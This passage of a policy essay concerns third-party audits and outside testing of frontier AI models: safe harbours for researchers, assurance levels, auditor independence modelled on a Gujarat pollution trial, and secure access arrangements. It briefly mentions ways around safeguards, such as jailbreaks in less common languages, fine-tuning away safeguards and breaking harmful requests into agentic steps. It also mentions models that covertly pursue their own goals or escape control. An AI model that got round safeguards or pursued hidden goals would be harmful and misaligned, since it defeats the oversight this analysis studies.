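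Under the Code, a team that the developer had accepted as an evaluator could also test the version with the fewest safeguards and read the model's chains of thought. This might show whether the model had failed to recognise the request or a filter had failed to catch it. The developer could also have to repeat its risk assessment because of the finding. The team might have to wait more than 30 business days to publish, since anyone could use the trick until the developer fixed it.

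Article 40 would be nearly useless in the first week. If the chatbot were ChatGPT, and the regulator accepted that the chat function was covered, the team could request data on how often users had received such answers in minority languages. It might wait four months for a decision, as the TikTok researchers did. The team could then use the data to check whether the fix had worked and whether anyone else had found the flaw first, which it could not learn from its own prompts.

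### People who only claim to be researchers

A legal safe harbour protects people based on what they do rather than who they claim to be, so the objection that a criminal could also claim to be doing research is weak. Someone who sold the nerve-agent instructions or used them to blackmail the developer would have broken the rules and could still be sued or prosecuted. The terms of service are also unlikely to deter a person planning a chemical attack.

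The objection is much stronger against protecting researchers' accounts. Closing an account can stop an attack in progress, whereas a later review cannot take back an answer the model has already given. Longpre and colleagues considered the problem manageable in 2024, when GPT-4 was among the leading models. Mistakes are more dangerous when a model can take over a company network in hours. Requiring university approval would exclude most impostors, but it might also exclude people like the artist whom Midjourney suspended. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a developer could choose only friendly institutions as partners.

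Uninvited testers are still worth some risk because they find flaws that contracted evaluators miss. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outsiders found after release, including weak safeguards in less common languages and ways to remove a model's safeguards by training it further through the developer's own interface. A contracted team with four days before a release can look for only a few dangers. Thousands of users with different languages and interests will try things the team did not think of, and they don't depend on the developer for future invitations.

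Developers also have a stronger commercial reason than in 2024 to discourage such testers, because an outsider's report of a bypass can now take a model off the market, as it did with Claude Fable 5. Letting developers define good faith is therefore risky.

The most defensible arrangement would probably give legal protection to everyone who follows the disclosure rules, including people with no institution behind them. Developers could protect accounts on the same terms for tests of bias, privacy or plagiarism, because someone who falsely claimed to be doing such research would do little harm. For tests involving weapons or hacking, they could reasonably require approval before protecting an account, provided that someone other than the developer decided who qualified.

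## Who audits, who pays and how secrets are protected

Researchers who test a model uninvited choose their own questions and pay for their own accounts. An auditor working under a law or an agreement has a client, a fee and inside access, each of which can compromise the work.

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord describes four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives reports from all of them. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

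Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may do the outside assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The criticism is valid even though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications.

### Four levels of assurance

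Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels don't grade the audited company, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time | Access | Confidence | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with chains of thought and the option to switch off filters; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Finds obvious faults in one system, but relies heavily on the company's word | Already |
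| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | Covers company practices as well as systems, but is unlikely to catch deliberate deception | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously | White-box access to all models; automated monitoring; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Much greater confidence about the whole company | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment soon |
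| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of weights, training data and hardware; several separate audit teams; unannounced visits | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment soon |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It classes METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as one of the first AAL-1 audits, though by the paper's own account some other professions would not call work at this level an audit. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But the auditor could not rule out an ability that takes more skill to bring out, or a second model that the company never mentioned.

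The lower levels support few conclusions about a company because an accurate finding about one part of it can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four kinds. A company may control its main product well while its staff use a riskier model that the auditor never sees. It may change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the audited system is no longer the one in use. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat carries them out in small steps as an agent. A company may also secure its public interface but protect its weights poorly, and someone who steals the weights can use the model without going through the interface.

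The dates for the top two levels look optimistic. When the paper appeared, outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to a closed model, and AAL-3 would require such access to every model a company has. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, the nonprofit auditing institute where Brundage works. These authors know the subject well, but they would have more work if governments adopted their scale.

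Existing and proposed laws do not match the levels exactly. Illinois's auditor will read the kind of governance documents covered by AAL-2, but may get no access to a model, which even AAL-1 includes. The European Commission can demand access close to that of AAL-3, but for an inspection rather than a relationship of several years. The FRONTIER Act's verifier would work continuously and could question staff, so it would probably come nearest to AAL-3 if it also won the dispute over access to the model's internals.

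### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

These levels mean little if the auditor has a reason to overlook problems. The best evidence on this comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid them directly.

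The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under different rules:

- The plants no longer picked their auditors, who were drawn at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Technical staff went back to re-measure a random sample of about a fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

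Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. In response, plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them, which suggests that the arrangement was more at fault than the auditors. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment its general rule in 2015.

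### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that hires its own auditor has the same power over that auditor as Gujarati factories had over theirs. Part of the remedy could also be applied to AI, with a government collecting the fees, paying auditors a fixed rate and choosing the auditor.

Re-checks of frontier AI audits would need a different design from those in Gujarat. If checkers there revisited a random fifth of all readings, an auditor who falsified ten had an 89% chance of having at least one of them revisited. A frontier AI auditor might sign only two or three reports a year, so if officials re-checked a random fifth of reports, they would miss a false one four times in five. With perhaps a dozen developers to watch, officials could re-check part of every report.

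Officials would also need to choose carefully which part of an evaluation to re-check. Two technicians measuring emissions from the same chimney should get roughly the same number. Repeating a test on a model is harder, according to the Frontier Model Forum, because answers vary from one run to the next, small changes in a prompt can alter the result, and a fair repetition needs a near-identical version of the model and complete records of the first test. A second evaluator may also get a different score because they are better at the job. Officials would have less trouble re-checking facts, such as whether a promised test took place and whether the version tested was the version released.

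Gujarat also had many plants and enough auditors for a lottery to work. A lottery among the few bodies that test frontier models might assign hacking experts to judge a biology test, or an evaluator to their former employer. The regulator could draw from a shortlist for each subject, but some shortlists would have only two or three names.

The largest difference between Gujarat's audits and AI audits may be the consequences of a bad report. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close, which is presumably why factories polluted less once auditors reported honestly. In Illinois, a bad audit does not itself lead to a penalty, and the FRONTIER Act does not clearly penalise a developer that rejects its verifier's advice. Gujarat's rules might therefore make AI auditors more truthful without changing what developers do. The trial also tested the rules as a package, so it is a weak guide for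 a legislature that wants to adopt only the cheapest one.

### Payment and conflicts in the laws and bills

Most of the schemes leave the choice of outsider with the developer.

| Scheme | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | Rules on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; the fee cannot depend on the result |
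| FRONTIER Act (verifiers) | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer | The verifier must be independent of the AI industry and loses its licence if it stops being so |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, with reasons to the AI Office | Not fixed | The evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management |
| EU inspections | The Commission | The Commission | Experts declare their interests; the Commission considers ties over at least the previous 12 months |
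| White House accord | Not fixed | Not fixed | None defined |
| Clearinghouse proposal | A federal clearinghouse | A pool of industry fees | Accreditation and neutral assignment |

The Illinois rules would bar an auditor from owning shares in the client or earning a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor would still have an incentive to please the client to win next year's contract. Gujarat's auditors had the same incentive. Illinois still lets the client choose its auditor and pay it directly, two features that the Gujarat trial removed.

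Consulting work can further weaken an auditor's independence. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, recalls that Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also advising it. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. This was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but the account mattered far more to the people who worked on it. Brundage and colleagues' conclusion from the case, that auditors become vulnerable when most of their revenue comes from a few large clients, is therefore a little too simple. A large accounting firm could truthfully tell Illinois that no AI company was an important client, even if the careers of its whole AI team depended on one.

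Desai describes a related case, in which a firm helps design a developer's safety controls and then returns to assess them. A ban on auditing one's own advice would be simple to write, and accountants already know such rules. Brundage and colleagues also recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. The waiting periods would have the most serious drawback, since they would shrink a field that is already small.

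AVERI has tried to solve the payment problem by refusing cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Brundage said that AVERI took no compensation for an audit involving Google DeepMind. It does accept free credits for using models from six companies, including Google DeepMind. Credits are less tempting than cash because they cannot pay salaries, but an evaluator that could not afford its tests without them still has something to lose. METR has also used OpenAI's credits to investigate OpenAI. Donations may support a few careful pilots, but they are a fragile basis for audits that a law requires every year.

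The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) contains the proposal closest to the Gujarat trial. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from the industry, help new firms enter the market and assign an auditor to each audit. The memo proposes leaving the audits to private firms, partly because of its prediction that recent Supreme Court decisions will weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. The clearinghouse could also come under partisan pressure, so choosing auditors by lottery among qualified firms would be safer than letting an official choose them.

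Because the fees are "opt-in", a developer that expected a bad report could stay out, and the careful companies would pay for everyone else. A compulsory levy need not be large. At 0.1% of revenue, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $500,000, about what Brundage and colleagues guess the lightest audit would cost. One with $20 billion would pay $20 million, probably more than the most demanding audit would cost. The European policy institute interface also considers the cost minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training.

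Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic's policy framework calls for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Fathom campaigns for licensed verifiers and welcomes the support. The Illinois law includes neither pooled funding nor a rule against shopping, and the FRONTIER Act would let a developer choose any licensed verifier.

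### The Access–Risk Matrix

A developer that can't choose its auditor will worry more about what the auditor might leak. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to work out which of these worries apply to which kind of access. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025, drew on 39 experts from developers, evaluators, governments and cybersecurity, and sent drafts out for review in early 2026. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, published the paper in May 2026.

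The Access–Risk Matrix pairs six types of access, from ordinary queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure, with seven categories of risk, and gives each combination an indicative severity.

All seven categories could arise when an evaluation firm spends a month studying a model's activations over a remote connection. A dishonest employee might copy the weights ("model theft") or collect enough information to build an imitation ("capability reconstruction"). Someone might tamper with the model ("model manipulation") or pass on a way around its safeguards ("jailbreak/safety bypass"). An honest employee might leave results on an unprotected laptop ("accidental exposure"), and a hacker might steal that employee's password ("credential compromise"). If nobody closes the account at the end of the month, the firm can still log in the following year ("access persistence").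 Any of these could lead to somebody using the model as a weapon, which the paper treats as a possible outcome rather than a separate category.

Hurel and colleagues match the risks with technical, procedural and contractual safeguards, and assign each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. The safeguards follow ordinary information security principles. In the example, the developer would give the firm the activations it needs but no way to download weights, set the account to expire on the last day, and plan for an eventual break-in. The firm would share the results only with staff who need them and collect only the data the test requires.

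This is more useful than arguing about "access" in general, because the two sides can discuss the particular risk behind a refusal. If a developer objects that credentials could be stolen, they can discuss passwords and expiry dates without giving up the test.

The severity ratings are still expert opinion, and the evidence behind them includes potential risks as well as known incidents. Google supported the project, and both developers and evaluators, who have opposing interests, took part. The matrix leaves out open models and government regulators, so it does not cover the European Commission's inspections, which may well involve the most sensitive access any law now provides.

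### What developers want to keep control of

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, argues that outside assessments complement internal ones rather than replace them, since a company's own staff know its systems best. It wants more dangerous models to be assessed in more depth. For a model far below a dangerous threshold, an outsider might only confirm a few of the company's results. For a model approaching the threshold, the outsider would also apply different methods, including attempts to break the safeguards.

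Lighter audits make sense for models far below the threshold, because nobody gains from a three-month audit of a weak model. But the developer's own tests determine how far below the threshold a model is judged to be. If a company's biology test is too easy to reveal what its model can do, the company will place the model far below the threshold and invite only a light check, which may not include a harder test. A rule could address this by requiring an outside evaluator to review the test's design before the company relies on the result. The Frontier Model Forum describes such reviews and considers them most valuable early, while the developer can still change the design.

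### Reading rooms and secure enclaves

The simplest way to let auditors see secrets without taking them away is to have them work in the developer's offices, as METR did at OpenAI and as Illinois will let developers require. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only some members of an audit team read the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This protects documents well, but it also lets the developer see which files the auditor requests.

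The paper also suggests that an AI could summarise material too sensitive for outsiders to read. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol's errors is a reason for caution, because METR would have had no way to notice those errors if it had seen only Sol's summaries of the transcripts.

A secure enclave is a sealed computing environment in which an evaluator can remotely run tests against a developer's model. Ideally, the evaluator never holds the weights, the developer never sees the questions, and only results that both sides have agreed to release leave the enclave. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens, writing on AVERI's site, calls this a middle ground "between 'share everything' and 'share nothing'" and complains that rules require security in audits but give little guidance on how to achieve it.

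Enclaves suit tests that an evaluator can write in advance. They are less convenient for open-ended investigation, when an evaluator sees an odd result and wants to run a test that nobody planned. An auditor also can't use them to find out why a manager approved a release, and still has to interview the manager.

### The supply of auditors

Few organisations can currently do this work, and the examples Hurel and colleagues give are specialised. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, METR measures how well models carry out substantial general tasks, Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity, and AVERI works on auditing itself. The British and American government institutes have wider expertise, but they cannot audit every company.

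The British government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) counted 524 firms in Britain that sell "AI assurance" in a looser sense, 84 of which specialised in it. Most of this work presumably concerns ordinary business systems, such as a hiring tool that may be biased. Even there, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) finds that the field is fragmented and its efforts are largely ad hoc.

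Frontier audits may need fewer people than the talk of shortages implies. If each of the twelve companies with safety frameworks in 2025 had an AAL-2 audit every year, and each audit occupied ten specialists for three months, the audits would take 360 person-months a year, or 30 people working full time. A permanent team of 20 at each company, for something like AAL-3, would take 240 people.

Finding 30 suitable people could still be difficult. They would need to understand pathogens, network attacks, the internals of models or corporate governance, and few people know more than one of these. Many of the best candidates work for developers, hold shares in them or have recently left them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms form consortia or subcontract, as the FRONTIER Act would let verifiers do. Desai also thinks that both technical evaluators and assurance professionals are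 needed. An accounting firm that signed the report would still have to understand the tests well enough to know when its subcontractor was wrong.

Money may be as much of an obstacle as skill. An evaluator that depends on donations and credits can't promise a biologist a job for five years. The Illinois law should help by creating predictable demand from 2028, and developers' fees will presumably follow. But those fees create the conflict of interest that Gujarat's central fund was designed to remove, so the field could grow quickly while becoming less independent.

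### Standards for the work

Auditors also need something to audit against, and Illinois will hold them to generally accepted standards even though few exist yet.

According to Desai, the American accountants' institute, AICPA, and a company called AIUC have combined SOC 2 examinations, an established review of a company's controls, with a certificate for AI agents called AIUC-1, under which testers retest the agent every quarter. This addresses one of the four abstraction errors, because a system that changes is tested again within three months. The certificate appears to be aimed at businesses that buy or sell agents, and a company could probably obtain it without anyone checking whether the underlying model could help to make a pathogen.

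Standards can also be set too early. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and prefer the model of penetration testing, in which companies hire people to break into their systems by whatever route works. A sensible first standard might specify what auditors must report about their work (who did it, how long they had and what they could not see) and leave the choice of tests open. Desai asks for much the same disclosures.

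### What a well-run audit could still miss

An independent, secure and competent audit can still examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public.

The first danger is clearest in Illinois, where an auditor may read everything a company has written about a model without testing the model itself. By contrast, the accord's auditor would, on paper, assess whether controls work during training as well as after release. But the accord does not define the auditor's task, so a company could choose which controls to show.

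The American state laws concentrate on catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues compared the coverage of several regimes and found that California's and New York's laws leave out what the paper calls emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or help with self-harm. The EU's Code partly covers them. These harms are already affecting people, while an AI-assisted pandemic has not yet happened, but an auditor who checks only what the state laws require has no reason to look for them. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that there is little agreement about which risks matter most, so the omission may partly reflect honest disagreement.

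The third danger, which grows as auditing succeeds, is that people will read more assurance into an audit than it provides. Brundage and colleagues count it as an advantage that a developer could use an audit in court as evidence of reasonable care, which is fair if the audit was thorough. But a judge or a customer may not know the difference between AAL-1 and AAL-3, and financial auditors have struggled for decades with a public that believes a clean audit rules out fraud. A company sued over a model that had escaped its controls could present a favourable and entirely accurate report based on three weeks of black-box testing.
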